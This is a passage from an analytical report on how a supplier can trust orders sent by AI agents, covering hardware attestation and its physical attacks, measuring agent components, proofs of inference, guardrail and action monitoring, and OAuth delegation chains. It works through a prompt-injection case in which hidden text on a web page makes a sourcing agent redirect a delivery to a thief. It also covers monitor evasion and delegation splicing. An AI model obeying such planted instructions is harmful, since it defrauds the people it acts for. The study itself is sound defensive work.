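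Intel's reply, which cites a 2021 paper on SGX that set out these limits, doesn't fully match its own white paper on TDX. The white paper claimed some defence against physical attacks on memory, including "capturing, modifying, relocating, splicing, and aliasing memory contents", and excluded only replay. Although it said "limited forms of attacks", customers could reasonably have expected more than TDX delivered. Intel also recommends a memory integrity mode on newer processors against attacks like Battering RAM. That mode can't fully protect against TEE.fail, because TEE.fail only reads memory and affects the same processor generations.

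The exclusion also means that, in the model Asad and colleagues describe, C trusts the cloud company not to tamper with the hardware it houses but distrusts the same company as the operator of the hypervisor. Whether that is reasonable depends on the company.

Physical security at a large cloud mostly keeps attackers away from the hardware. The Ritual engineer describes Google's data centres as having armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of access control. A rogue administrator who can log in to the host from home may never get physical access to its memory modules, and an attack inside the building would probably require several people to keep it secret. An insider with 15 minutes alone at the rack could still carry out the attack, and a government can demand the operator's cooperation.

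At a small hosting firm, the person who administers the host may also replace its faulty memory. The exclusion then removes much of the protection C was relying on.

Hardware evidence is not reliable when the machine's operator is anonymous. Some blockchain networks let anyone join who could present valid attestation, so the people with physical access to the machines were the ones the network didn't trust. The WireTap paper recommends that networks stop admitting arbitrary machines. According to the Ritual engineer, every network that published a response to the attacks either already restricted its operators or began to.

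C may not know which case it faces. B's contract might name cloud 2, but B may since have moved its agent to a cheaper host, and an ordinary TDX report doesn't contain the building's address or its owner's name. The $1,000 cost of the equipment doesn't protect C much either, because a forger doesn't have to recover it from one order of 4,720 euros. The same key works for every later order and at every other supplier until somebody revokes it.

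### Patches and revocation

Firmware updates fix the software flaws, and C can check whether many of these fixes are in place. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists fixes released in November and December 2025 for its main server processors, along with a bit in the attestation report that a verifier can check. A bulletin from AMD (2026) lists such bits and version numbers for the flaws it announced in May. The latest attestation report format also records which mitigations were active when the virtual machine started and which are active now, so a verifier can tell if the machine was patched only after the virtual machine started.

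Computer manufacturers got the fixes on AMD's release dates, but customers then had to wait for the manufacturers' own updates. If C raises its minimum version on the release date, it will reject honest machines for a while, but if it waits, it will accept vulnerable ones. A forger with an extracted key can set the bits to whatever C requires.

No update stops the memory attacks. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that microcode can't change the memory encryption of existing processors, so those processors will remain vulnerable.

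The chip maker can revoke a stolen key's certificate once it learns of the theft. C's verifier downloads the chip maker's list of revoked certificates and rejects any report that depends on one. But forged reports look like genuine ones, so the chip maker may never learn that a key was stolen. Sakurai adds that even after someone notifies the chip maker, the revocation list may take time to update.

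Elod, in *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, a question on Intel's user forum, points out that someone could extract the key from a processor, sell the processor second-hand and use the key months or years later. The new owner of an Intel machine can do a factory reset before using the processor, which gives the machine a new platform identity. This helps against a previous owner, but not against an operator who attacks the machine after the reset.

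### Who has the machine?

If C can't rule out physical attacks, it can try to find out who could carry them out. Sakurai designed TEE Anchor (September 2026), the signed chip certificate from the previous section, mainly for this purpose. Suppose an attacker steals a key from a server in their garage and uses it to forge a report. The chip maker's certificate still ties that key to the garage server, and cloud 2 never signed a certificate for that server, so the report fails even though its signature is valid.

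In tests on an Intel TDX machine, the extra check added 36% to ordinary verification time, and registering a chip took 5.7 to 7.1 milliseconds. The Arm version ran only in an emulator because no production hardware was available. The tests confirm that TEE Anchor takes little time to run, but its security depends on assumptions that benchmarks can't check: attackers can't physically reach the organisation's machines, nobody tampered with the hardware on its way there, and keys don't leak by other routes. Shen and Qin's attack contradicts the last assumption for Milan processors, since a remote intruder who fully controls one of cloud 2's hosts could extract the seed of a registered chip.

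The operator also has to keep its list current. If cloud 2 sells a server and forgets to revoke its certificate, the buyer has physical control of a machine that is still registered.

There are several other ways to learn who has the machine:

| Evidence | Who vouches for the machine | What C has to trust besides the chip maker's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's provider key, which AWS uses on shared machines | AMD, which certifies a key for one cloud provider | The provider's physical security |
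| Intel Platform Ownership Endorsement | The owner of an Intel machine | The owner's physical security and records |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation that runs machines with one of four TEEs | That organisation's physical security and records |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud provider, through a TPM | The provider, and the TPM |
| Proof of Cloud | Members of an alliance who inspected the machine | The inspectors, and that nobody has moved the machine since |

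Intel's endorsement became more practical during 2026. The Ritual engineer wrote that its tooling hadn't shipped, but by September Sakurai was describing the tooling as part of Intel's attestation software. The engineer knew of no equivalent for AMD.

Only Proof of Cloud tries to establish a location, and it takes the most work. People have to visit each machine, and Sakurai notes that new entries need a majority vote of the members. The charter also describes continuous monitoring, but the Ritual engineer found only the human inspections in operation. C can't use an inspection in March to establish where the server is in October.

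### Requiring more than one root

C could also refuse to depend on a single chip maker or operator. Suppose the chance that an attacker controls any one of them is p = 5%, a figure chosen only for illustration, and that the chances are independent. If C requires valid evidence from three, a forger has to control all three:

`p³ = 0.0125%`

If C accepts evidence from any one of the three, the forger needs only the weakest:

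`1 − (1 − p)³ ≈ 14.3%`

A verifier that accepts evidence from AMD, Intel or AWS makes forgery easier than one that accepts only AMD evidence, unless it requires several kinds of evidence for the same order.

B could have one copy of its sourcing agent choose a supplier, then have three machines under different operators check the finished order against fixed rules such as the price limit. C would accept the order only if all three machines had signed it. Running the agent three times and comparing the orders would be a less reliable check, because language models often give different answers to the same question and three untampered copies might choose three suppliers.

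The second formula also gives the chance that Ana's limit leaks, because each of the three machines has to know it. The Ritual engineer says that, in general, adding operators strengthens integrity but weakens confidentiality. C mostly wants integrity, while Firm A wants to keep its limit secret from its suppliers, so they may want different numbers of machines.

Multiplying the failure probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent, and they are only partly independent. TEE.fail worked on both Intel and AMD processors because both encrypt memory in the same predictable way. Three machines in one building also share the same guards.

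### The cloud as its own verifier

When the cloud operator is also the verifier, C must again trust the operator. The three largest clouds require this trust to different degrees.

On Azure, the hardware's launch measurement covers a layer of Microsoft's software beneath B's virtual machine. That layer reports on B's software through a virtual TPM, and Microsoft offers a service that checks the evidence and signs the result. Microsoft has published the layer's source code, but according to the Ritual engineer, nobody outside the company can confirm that the running version was built from it. AWS's Nitro hypervisor signs its own evidence, so C has no chip maker's signature to check instead.

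Google's ordinary TDX machines have the opposite problem. They produce standard Intel evidence, which C or a verifier of its choice can check without asking Google. But at the time of the post, Google signed nothing showing that the machine was in its data centre. The engineer says he could start Google's published firmware in his basement and get evidence that looks exactly the same. Google was reportedly working on a way to tie the evidence to its own machines.

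Ideally, C would have both the chip maker's signed evidence, checked by a verifier that cloud 2 doesn't run, and cloud 2's signed statement that the chip is one of its own. The first makes it harder for cloud 2 to lie about B's software, and the second lets C reject the server in the garage.

Cloud 2 can still open its own servers and vouch for them afterwards. When a reader of the forum post asked whether the advice was therefore to "just trust GCE/Azure/AWS", the author replied that the large clouds close the gap in physical custody but conceded that the risk from governments remains. For C, the answer is a qualified yes. Even with both signatures, C has to trust cloud 2 as a company, but it no longer has to trust B's engineers, cloud 2's other customers or, if the known software flaws are patched, the administrators who can log in to the host. On an order for 400 bearings on credit, C's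 bigger risk is probably that Firm A won't pay the invoice.

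## What does attested software tell a receiver about an AI agent's behaviour?

Suppose the hardware can be trusted and C has a valid report showing that the approved version of B's sourcing agent sent the order. C learns less about the agent's behaviour from this report than it would about an ordinary program's. A reviewer could read an ordinary program's source code and work out what it does with a price limit, but most of an agent's source code collects text, sends it to a language model and carries out the tool calls the model generates.

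### Six parts of an agent

The order that reaches C depends on the agent's program, the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), the system prompt (B's standing instructions to the model), the tools, the memory of earlier tasks, and the text the agent receives while it works. All six are bytes, so a program can hash any of them. But a hash helps C only if someone can say beforehand what its value should be.

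| Part | When someone can measure it | Who can measure it | Is there a reference value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Before it runs | The processor or measured startup code | Yes, one per release |
| Model weights | When the model loads | Whoever runs the model | Yes, if the developer publishes a hash |
| System prompt | When the program loads it | The agent's program | For fixed text only |
| Tools | When they load | B for tools on its own machine, the operator for remote tools | For code on B's machine, and for remote tools if the operator offers evidence |
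| Memory | At any time, but it changes with each task | The agent's program | Only for an empty or frozen memory |
| Incoming text | On arrival | The agent's program | No |

If B runs the model itself, its measured program can hash the weight files as it loads them. Otsuka and colleagues describe a proposal that puts a hash of the model's parameters into the agent's identity document, so any change to the model invalidates the identity.

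B can also publish a hash of its system prompt, but many prompts have blanks that the program fills in for each task, such as the customer's name and the date. B then has to publish the template and have the measured program fill in the blanks. Even with the full text, a reviewer can't treat "never exceed the customer's limit" as an enforced rule, because the model will usually, but not always, follow it.

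If the sourcing agent uses a remote tool, such as another company's search service, the agent's own report shows at most the address of that service. The survey *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) places external tools and interfaces outside the trusted boundary even when every agent runs in its own attested machine. It also notes that protecting the model doesn't automatically protect the memory service or the connections to tools.

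An agent's memory has no useful reference value once the agent has started work. B could wipe the memory after every order, but then the agent would forget which suppliers delivered late. Encryption can stop cloud 2's operator from editing the memory, but it doesn't help if the agent saved something false. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) lists stored memory, documents, emails and web pages among the routes for prompt injection.

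### A harmful order that passes every check

Here is how such an attack could reach C.

1. Firm A's purchasing agent asks the sourcing agent for 400 bearings for at most 5,000 euros, delivered to Firm A's factory.
2. The sourcing agent searches the web and opens a page that seems to belong to a bearing reseller. In white text on a white background, the page tells purchasing assistants that C now delivers through a regional warehouse, and gives an address.
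3. The agent's program adds the text of the page to the model's context, as its developers intended.
4. The model proposes an order to C for 400 bearings at 4,720 euros, with delivery to the warehouse and the invoice to Firm A.
5. The program finds that the price is under the limit, signs the order and sends it.

C's verifier finds nothing wrong. B's issuer signed the certificate, and the agent holds the matching key. The report is fresh, the measurement matches, and the hash of the order shows that nobody changed it on the way. C ships the bearings, a thief collects them from the warehouse, and Firm A refuses to pay for goods it never received.

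Here, the processor runs only approved code throughout, whereas the malformed PDF described earlier let the attacker run their own code. A hash of the weights and the system prompt would also have matched. Restarting the machine removes the hostile text from the context, but if the agent has saved "C delivers through the regional warehouse" in its memory, the next order will have the same fault.

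Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, found that identity and configuration checks made no real difference to how often agents resisted prompt injection. They simulated universities whose agents exchange student records, and hid an instruction in advising notes that an agent would read. The agents resisted it in 51% of trials without any checks, and in 52% with checks on the caller's identity, the model, the tools, the system prompt and each database access.

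Any resistance came from the models. Two of the five never resisted, while another resisted in 93% of trials. All five, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, were small or old by late-2026 standards, and newer models may do better. But C can't tell from a measurement how often a model will resist, and even at 93%, C would receive seven bad orders for every hundred attempts.

### Which model answered?

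In step 4, the model probably ran on another company's computers, so attesting the agent shows at most which address it called. If the program also accepts only a particular TLS certificate, C can tell that the agent reached the model provider and not an impostor. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses this arrangement with GPT-5.1 and leaves the verifier to decide whether to trust the outside interface.

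*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways for a provider to save money by changing what runs behind the address: using a smaller model or less precise numbers (quantisation), skipping layers, shortening the context, or reusing a stored answer to a similar question. Song argues that the customer can't detect this from the text alone if the provider does it to only a small share of requests. A provider might also replace a model as a routine upgrade and forget to tell anyone.

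B could simply state which model it uses. *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile* (McGuinness, July 2026 draft) defines a signed token that names a particular running agent and, optionally, its model and version. The signer is called an "agent attester", but it is usually the platform that runs the agent, and no hardware needs to be involved.

The claim names the main model in the agent's configuration. The platform may send individual steps to other models without making the claim false, so the order to C could come from a cheaper model that isn't named in the token. If the platform changes the main model, the attester has to issue new evidence, but the authorisation server can't detect if it doesn't. An access token issued before the change keeps the old model name until it expires.

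McGuinness distinguishes a platform's claims about itself from hardware evidence and from statements by an independent party. No standard field identifies which of these C has received. The authorisation server may receive hardware evidence about the environment the agent runs in, but by default it doesn't pass that evidence on to C. McGuinness therefore forbids receivers to treat a platform's claim about its own model as independently verified. The claim still has some value in a dispute, because if it is false, B has signed a false statement.

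If the model runs in a TEE, C can get stronger evidence. The measured program hashes the weights as it loads them onto a confidential graphics processor, and the hardware signs a report that covers the hash. This also works for secret weights, since C needs only the hash. But if nobody outside the provider can examine the weights, C can confirm that the model is the same as last week, not that it is the one the provider tested and described.

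The slowdown seems modest. Bodea, Misono and colleagues claim in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) that their system, which uses AMD processors and NVIDIA H100s, performs as well as unprotected deployments. Song objects that this approach transfers trust to the chip maker's keys and firmware, and isn't available on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. The physical attacks in the previous section make the first objection serious where C doesn't trust the operator.

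### Testing for substitution

Without the provider's cooperation, B or an auditor can send test questions and look for signs of a different model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) compared benchmark scores and found that quantised models score almost the same as the originals. An auditor could tell them apart by repeating the tests many times, but usage limits and costs usually prevent this. A provider that hasn't disclosed its temperature setting, which controls how randomly the model picks words, can also blame a low score on that setting.

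*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a way to check whether an API is serving the open-weight model it claims to serve. Because anyone can download the weights, the auditor can run a trusted copy of the model and rank each API answer among the copy's answers. If both come from the same model, the ranks should be spread evenly. The test was more likely than earlier methods to detect a provider answering only some requests with a 4-bit version of Google's Gemma 2 model.

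Audits record how an endpoint answered test questions on certain days. B can use the results as grounds to change provider, but C can't use them to determine which model produced this particular order.

*SVIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to check individual answers. The provider must return some of the model's internal values with the text, and the user tests these values with a small program trained to recognise the right model. A secret makes the values harder to fake. The test rejected the right model less than 5% of the time and accepted a wrong one less than 3% of the time, and each check took under 0.01 seconds.

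A 5% false alarm rate would still mean rejecting 50 of every 1,000 honest answers, so C shouldn't refuse an order after one failed test. B could reasonably investigate a provider that fails 200 times in 1,000. SVIP was made for open models, and Song points out that methods like it need information that customers of closed models lack, such as the weights and the full hidden context.

### Proving the calculation

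A proof of inference uses mathematics in place of hardware or statistics. The provider first publishes a commitment to its weights, which works like a hash and prevents the provider from changing the weights later. With each answer, the provider sends a proof that the committed weights produced this output from this input. A zero-knowledge proof does this without revealing the weights.

Checking a calculation can take much less computation than repeating it. Most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication. A verifier can check whether `AB = C` by picking a random vector `r` and comparing `A(Br)` with `Cr`. This takes far fewer operations than multiplying `A` by `B`, and a wrong product will almost certainly fail the check. Proof systems use more elaborate versions of this idea to cover the whole model.

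The provider's work takes the most computation. The table gives figures for several systems, taken from Song, *Sable* (a November 2026 paper on the proof system of that name), and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). A picosecond (ps) is a trillionth of a second.

| System | Cost to the provider | What the proof covers or reveals |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 388 seconds for Llama-2-7B; 30.2 ps per parameter and token for a 13-billion-parameter model | The whole calculation, with approximations; hides the weights |
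| Sable | 0.48 to 0.75 ps per parameter and token | The whole calculation, including rounding; not zero-knowledge |
| FlashProve | 0.56 ps per active parameter and token | The whole calculation in simplified arithmetic; hides the weights |
| Lightweight proofs | 5.8 milliseconds to commit to a run of Llama-2-7B | Only a sample; reveals some weights |
| FlashProve-Next | 450 seconds for a model with 0.6 billion parameters | Only a sample; meant to hide the weights |

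These rates allow a rough estimate for B. If its model has 32 billion parameters and handles 1,000 tokens (pieces of words), then at Sable's better rate:

`32 × 10⁹ × 1,000 × 0.48 × 10⁻¹² s ≈ 15 seconds`

At the slower rate it would take 24 seconds. A sourcing agent that reads several web pages might handle 20,000 tokens. That would take five to eight minutes, and probably longer, because some of the model's work grows faster than the length of the text. C could wait that long before shipping 4,720 euros' worth of bearings. C would also need a provider willing to dedicate hardware to proofs and to accept that Sable doesn't protect its weights.

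Sable's rates imply that zkLLM would take about 13 minutes to prove a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model, far less than the older estimate of about 18 days that *DiFR* (2025) repeats. That estimate multiplies zkLLM's reported 803 seconds by 2,000, but those 803 seconds appear to have already covered about 2,000 tokens.

Song's approach is to check random samples. If a share σ of the work is wrong and the verifier checks k samples, the chance of missing all the errors is:

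`(1 − σ)ᵏ`

With the threshold σ set at 50%, twenty samples would miss cheating about once in a million attempts. Song's standard version uses 105 samples in each of three groups, because a dishonest provider could prepare huge numbers of proofs and send only one that happened to pass. The provider can still skip just under half of the work on every answer without detection. Lowering the threshold to 10% takes 2,073 samples in total and about 6.6 times as much proving work.

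This allowance matters more for an order than for an essay, because changing a few words in an order can change the delivery address. A provider that does the full calculation and then changes a few words of the output stays below the threshold, and Song lists such tampering among the things the system doesn't prevent.

FlashProve-Next is also the work of one independent researcher, Song, who hasn't finished showing that its fastest version keeps the provider's secrets. A receiver can check the eight-megabyte proof in about 10 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

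None of these methods would have stopped the order to the warehouse, because the model that read the hostile page and proposed the order was the right one, with the right weights.

### Attesting that a check ran

Researchers looked for ways to attest more than code long before language models. In 2004, Haldar, Chandra and Franz proposed "semantic remote attestation", which would cover a program's higher-level properties as well as its measurement (recounted in Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026, *Attestation is All You Need*). Their approach relied on a virtual machine, here meaning a trusted layer that runs the program and can observe it. The receiver verifies the attestation of this layer and relies on the layer for statements about the program.

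Proof-of-Guardrail applies a similar idea to agents. A guardrail is a check on what an agent receives, does or produces. Jin and colleagues put a public guardrail inside a wrapper program and start the wrapper in an AWS Nitro enclave, so AWS's signed measurement covers both. The wrapper then loads the developer's private agent and passes all its inputs and outputs through the guardrail. For each input x and response r, it requests an attestation document containing:

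`d = Hash(x, r)`

The receiver checks AWS's signature and the measurement, then computes d from its own copies of x and r. This way, B could show that a known check ran on this order without revealing how its agent works.

In tests with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, verification detected all 10 attempts with an altered guardrail, all 100 with an altered document and all 100 with an altered response. Running in the enclave made the guardrails and the agent's responses 25% to 38% slower. Producing a document took about 98 milliseconds, and checking it took about 5. The enclave needed a machine that costs $0.192 an hour, compared with $0.0104 for a small ordinary one, mainly because everything inside an enclave has to fit in memory.

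In our example, C would have trouble checking a hash that includes x, the purchasing agent's request, because x contains Ana's confidential price limit. Jin and colleagues allow the wrapper to hash only the response. C can then check that the guardrail approved this order, but not which request the order was meant to fulfil.

A guardrail can also run as intended and be wrong. Llama Guard 3, a language model that Jin and colleagues used as a guardrail, recognised only 54% of the unsafe examples in their test. Since the guardrail is public, a dishonest developer can try different wordings in private until one gets through. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against advertising the proof as a proof of safety. They also point out that an agent able to run commands inside the enclave might bypass the guardrail, and suggest letting developers add prompts but not code.

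Llama Guard wouldn't have stopped the order to the warehouse even if it classified everything correctly, because an order for bearings doesn't look like unsafe content. A much simpler guardrail would have kept the hostile page from redirecting the goods. The wrapper could have copied the delivery address from the purchasing agent's request and rejected any order with a different one.

Bodea and colleagues enforce rules of this kind in their Omega system. Its Trusted Agent Platform runs many agents inside one confidential virtual machine and uses AMD's privilege levels to keep them apart. A more privileged program, the orchestrator, intercepts each agent's calls to tools and other agents and checks them against a written policy. Because the agent can't alter the orchestrator, even a model that follows a planted instruction can't make a call the policy forbids.

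Omega also gives each agent an identity that combines hashes of its image, its model and other components. It measures the shared platform once, then measures only what differs between agents. Bodea and colleagues chose a shared platform because a separate confidential machine for each agent takes about 18 seconds to start, and AMD's processors support only about 500 per server. They report that Omega's policies blocked a range of attacks from a public benchmark, and that messages between agents took less than a tenth as long as messages between separate machines.

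Omega's protection depends on the assumption that components keep behaving as expected after they pass measurement, and it doesn't cover outside services. C would also have to read the policy, because a rule such as "The agent may place orders with C for up to 5,000 euros" would allow delivery to any warehouse.

### Checking configuration and actions

Nguyen and Husain's ATI checks an agent's configuration just before the agent calls its model. It compares the model, one tool and a hash of the system prompt with approved values. Nguyen and Husain call this attestation, but in their experiments the comparison was unsigned and ran in the same process as the agent.

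| Attack | Stopped just before adding the configuration check | Stopped with it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone replaces the model | 0% | 100% |
| Someone changes the system prompt | 27% | 100% |
| Someone replaces a tool with a harmful version | 81% | 100% |

Model substitution is hard to notice. In the first row, the replacement model did its job normally, so nothing in the results revealed the substitution. Across all 14 attacks, ATI raised the share stopped from 43% to 84%, though this includes some values the researchers inferred rather than measured. For the 11 attacks they measured throughout, the share rose from 40% to 80%. Much of that improvement came from checks on certificates and database access. All the checks together took about 174 microseconds per request.

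In the experiments, the system checked the configuration only once, where a request first entered the network. In our example, it would have checked Firm A's purchasing agent but not the sourcing agent that read the hostile page. The tool check compared only the names of a module and a function, so an attacker could change the code and keep the names.

Nguyen and Husain have also released a software package that is closer to what C needs. The caller's issuer lists the approved model, tools and prompt in the agent's credential, the caller's host signs a report of what is running now, and the receiver compares the two. They haven't measured how well this version resists attacks, and they acknowledge that a compromised host can sign a false report.

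Li and colleagues built AEGIS to monitor the actions of agents on research computing clusters, where agents process data with all the permissions of the scientist who started them. Before a job starts, AEGIS sets limits on which files the agent may open, which addresses it may contact, which tools it may use and how much data it may send. The scientist can write these limits, choose a template, or have a language model derive them from the job description.

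While the agent works, a monitor in the operating system's kernel records its requests to open files, start programs and use the network. Every second, the monitor signs a summary and sends it to a central verifier, which can slow, suspend or end the job. Li and colleagues call this "behavioral attestation". No hardware signs the summary, and the system depends on the kernel being trustworthy.

AEGIS detected all four kinds of attack tested, in all three trials of each, after about half a second. By then the agents had typically sent between 50 and 519 bytes, which is very little of a genomics dataset but enough to contain an API key. In a separate controlled test, AEGIS caught one of the four attacks only when it used an optional list of known injection patterns.

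It raised no false alarms in 42 harmless actions, but the sample is small. Even if the actions were independent, the true false alarm rate could be as high as about 7%.

AEGIS sends its evidence to the cluster's own verifier, so C would have to rely on a statement from whoever runs that verifier. The order to the warehouse would probably also comply with every limit, because the sourcing agent has permission to contact C and the changed address adds only a few bytes. The monitor counts bytes but can't read an encrypted order. If the hostile page had instead told the agent to send Firm A's purchasing history to an unknown server, AEGIS could have detected the connection.

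### Does C need to know the agent's intent?

Otsuka and colleagues argue that no existing mechanism can establish what an agent is trying to do, and that more engineering alone won't change that. Measurements describe the agent's components, and the same components can produce a good order at 10:00 and a bad one at 11:00 because the agent read a different page in between. Even the same input can lead to different outputs, since models choose words partly at random. Proofs of inference don't solve this problem, because a model performs the same kind of calculation whether it follows an attacker's instruction or Ana's.

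McGuinness similarly concludes that a chain of signed tokens can record which agent acted but doesn't constrain what an agent under an attacker's influence does within its permissions.

One can reply that C doesn't need to know the agent's intent. If C has proof that a check it understands approved the order, it can rely on that check instead. Jin and colleagues argue, more modestly, that proving a guardrail ran leaves a dishonest developer fewer ways to cheat.

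This reply is convincing when a fixed rule can recognise the harm. The wrong delivery address is an example, though C hardly needs attestation to catch it, because C could compare the address with the one it has on file for Firm A and ask about any difference.

Proof from B is more useful when the rule depends on information that C doesn't have. If the sourcing agent splits its purchase between C and a competitor to get past Ana's limit, a wrapper around B's agent handles both orders and can refuse the second. C would still need to know that the limit in the wrapper came from Ana, which is a question of authority.

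The argument about intent is stronger when nobody can write a rule for the wrapper to enforce. Suppose the hostile page leaves the address alone but causes the model to treat a cheaper bearing as equivalent to the one Ana needs. The wrapper can check the order against a part number if Ana gave one, but not against a request for "the bearings that fit our conveyor". B could check the choice with a second model and prove to C that it did so, but the second model can be wrong too, and an attacker can write the page to mislead both. C would do better to ask Firm A to confirm the part number before shipping.

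## How can a receiver tell on whose authority an agent acts?

The order that reaches C names Ana and Firm A, but B's agent could have entered any names. C needs evidence that Ana gave permission and of how much she permitted. Companies usually produce this evidence with OAuth.

### From Ana's approval to an access token

OAuth is easiest to follow inside one company. Firm A's purchasing agent wants to use Firm A's purchasing system on Ana's behalf, and Kasselman and colleagues recommend these steps:

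1. The agent sends Ana's browser to Firm A's authorisation server with a list of the permissions it wants, called scopes.
2. Ana logs in to the server, preferably with a passkey, and approves the list. The agent never handles her login.
3. The server sends a one-time code to the agent through the browser.
4. The agent returns the code and authenticates with its own workload credential.
5. The server issues an access token that names Ana in the `sub` field and the agent in the `client_id` field.

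A thief who intercepts the code can't redeem it without the agent's credential. The purchasing system has to consider both names when it decides what to allow.

Ana may also click "yes" in the agent's own chat window. Kasselman and colleagues rightly don't accept this as authorisation, since the agent's program controls the window and could report a click that never happened. They want the authorisation server to ask Ana directly, for example through a notification on her phone. They concede that the existing protocol for this doesn't fit well when the agent needs approval halfway through a task.

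### A token after two exchanges

Ana's token works only at Firm A's purchasing system, so the agents need other tokens to reach B and C. The standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines how a program sends one token to an authorisation server and gets back another, usually for a different service.

Let's assume for now that all three companies use the same authorisation server. The purchasing agent hands in Ana's token together with its own credential and gets a token for B's sourcing agent. The sourcing agent then hands in the token it received, again with its own credential, and gets a token for C. Leaving out the times, this second token contains:

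```
{
  "iss": "https://as.example",
  "aud": "https://orders.supplier-c.example",
  "sub": "ana@firm-a.example",
  "scope": "orders.create",
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://provider-b.example/sourcing-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "spiffe://firm-a.example/purchasing-agent"
    }
  }
}
```

The authorisation server (`iss`) issued the token for use at C (`aud`), and Ana (`sub`) is the principal. The outer `act` identifies the current actor, B's sourcing agent. The inner `act` identifies the purchasing agent, which acted earlier. More exchanges would deepen the nesting, with the oldest actor always innermost.

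If the agents had submitted only the tokens and not their own credentials, the result would have been what Jones and colleagues call impersonation. The new token would name only Ana, and C could not tell that an agent was using it.

C might want to accept orders for Firm A only if they started with Firm A's purchasing agent, but the standard doesn't allow this. C may base its decision only on the top-level fields and the current actor, and earlier actors are "informational only". The purchasing agent hasn't signed its own entry. The token has one signature, which covers all of it and shows that the authorisation server recorded this history.

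*Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)* (Chhaya, 2026) describes how an attacker could create a false delegation history. In our example, an intruder controls B's sourcing agent, which holds a token from Ana, and also obtains the credential of a payment agent that has only worked for another customer. The intruder submits both to the authorisation server, which checks each separately and finds both valid. The server then signs a token that identifies the payment agent as acting for Ana, although nobody at Firm A has ever dealt with that agent.

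Chhaya anticipates the objection that C should ignore the history anyway, and responds that companies use it in audits and to check whether a person was involved. A simpler answer is that the false entry in this token is the current actor, which C is allowed to rely on.

The standard's text allows the attack because it doesn't require the server to check that the two inputs belong to the same task. But Chhaya developed the attack with AI tools, describes no test on a real product, and asked the OAuth working group to validate it. In one variant, the payment agent willingly hands over its credential. The resulting history is hard to call false, because the sourcing agent did pass on Ana's authority, though without permission. An optional field, `may_act`, addresses this by listing who may act for Ana, so the server can refuse anyone else. It doesn't help if the intruder has taken over an agent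 on the list.

Several drafts from 2026 try to give receivers a delegation history they can check, though receivers can't count on any of them yet. *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate field with a cryptographically verifiable record of each delegation. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines six profiles, some of which disclose only part of the chain. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) addresses the more basic problem that different kinds of tokens have no consistent way to represent an actor.

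### From Firm A to Supplier C

Each company has its own authorisation server. *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues, 2026) describes how to carry identity and authorisation from one company to another. The first company's server issues a "grant", a short-lived signed JWT addressed to the second company's server. The agents repeat this procedure each time a request passes to another company.

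1. The purchasing agent exchanges Ana's token at Firm A's server for a grant addressed to B's server.
2. It presents the grant to B's server, which checks Firm A's signature and returns an access token for the sourcing agent.
3. The purchasing agent calls the sourcing agent with this token and the details of the purchase.
4. Once the sourcing agent has chosen C, it exchanges the token at B's server for a grant addressed to C's server.
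5. It presents this grant to C's server, which checks B's signature and returns an access token for the ordering interface.
6. The sourcing agent sends the order with this last token.

| Document | Who signs it | What it asserts | What C can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's access token | Firm A's server | Ana gave the purchasing agent these permissions | Nothing, because C never receives it |
| Grant for B | Firm A's server | The purchasing agent is acting for Ana, up to 5,000 euros | Nothing, because C never receives it |
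| Token for the sourcing agent | B's server | The caller may use the sourcing agent on Ana's behalf | Nothing, because C never receives it |
| Grant for C | B's server | The sourcing agent is acting for Ana, up to 5,000 euros | B's signature, but not whether the content is true |
| Token for the ordering interface | C's server | C's server accepted the grant | Everything its own server recorded |

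C therefore gets no signature from Ana or Firm A. It relies on B's statement that Ana exists, approved the purchase and has a limit of 5,000 euros. If B's server writes 50,000 instead, C can't detect the change.

The draft lets each server add, remove or change fields, which it may do for ordinary reasons. For instance, C may know Ana by a customer number, or B may not want to pass on everything Firm A sent. In the draft's example, a bank passes a customer's transaction limit to a payment company but removes the account type.

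The draft also doesn't define how to write such a limit, so the companies have to agree on what it means. Our order comes to 4,720 euros before tax and 5,616.80 with 19% VAT. If the field contains only "5000", the receiver can't tell whether Ana's limit includes tax, and if it does, the order exceeds it.

With workload identity, C accepted B's keys only for names in B's own trust domain, but here C has to accept B's statement about an employee of Firm A. C could limit the risk by accepting such statements only for customers who have told C that B buys for them.

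Better still, B's agent could go back to Firm A after choosing C and ask for a grant addressed to C's server. C would then have Firm A's own signature on the limit. This works if Firm A and C already have each other's keys, but not if the sourcing agent has just found C on the web. The grant is a bearer token, so C should accept it only once and only from B's authenticated agent.

*OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains*, a draft by Schwenkschuster and colleagues, is closer to being a standard than any other proposal in this section for passing authority between companies. It was in the queue for final publication in August 2026. The draft's public IETF record (2026) lists implementations from Okta, Auth0 and Ping Identity, and in the open-source program Keycloak.

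### Transaction tokens inside one company

C's ordering interface probably passes the order to separate programs for stock, invoicing and shipping. If it forwards the access token to all of them, an intruder in the shipping program could use the token to place new orders.

*Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) proposes that the ordering interface exchange the access token for one that covers only this order. The new token would identify the principal and the program that requested it, and would include an order number and details that must not change, such as 400 bearings and 4,720 euros. The shipping program could then detect if someone changed the quantity to 4,000 on the way.

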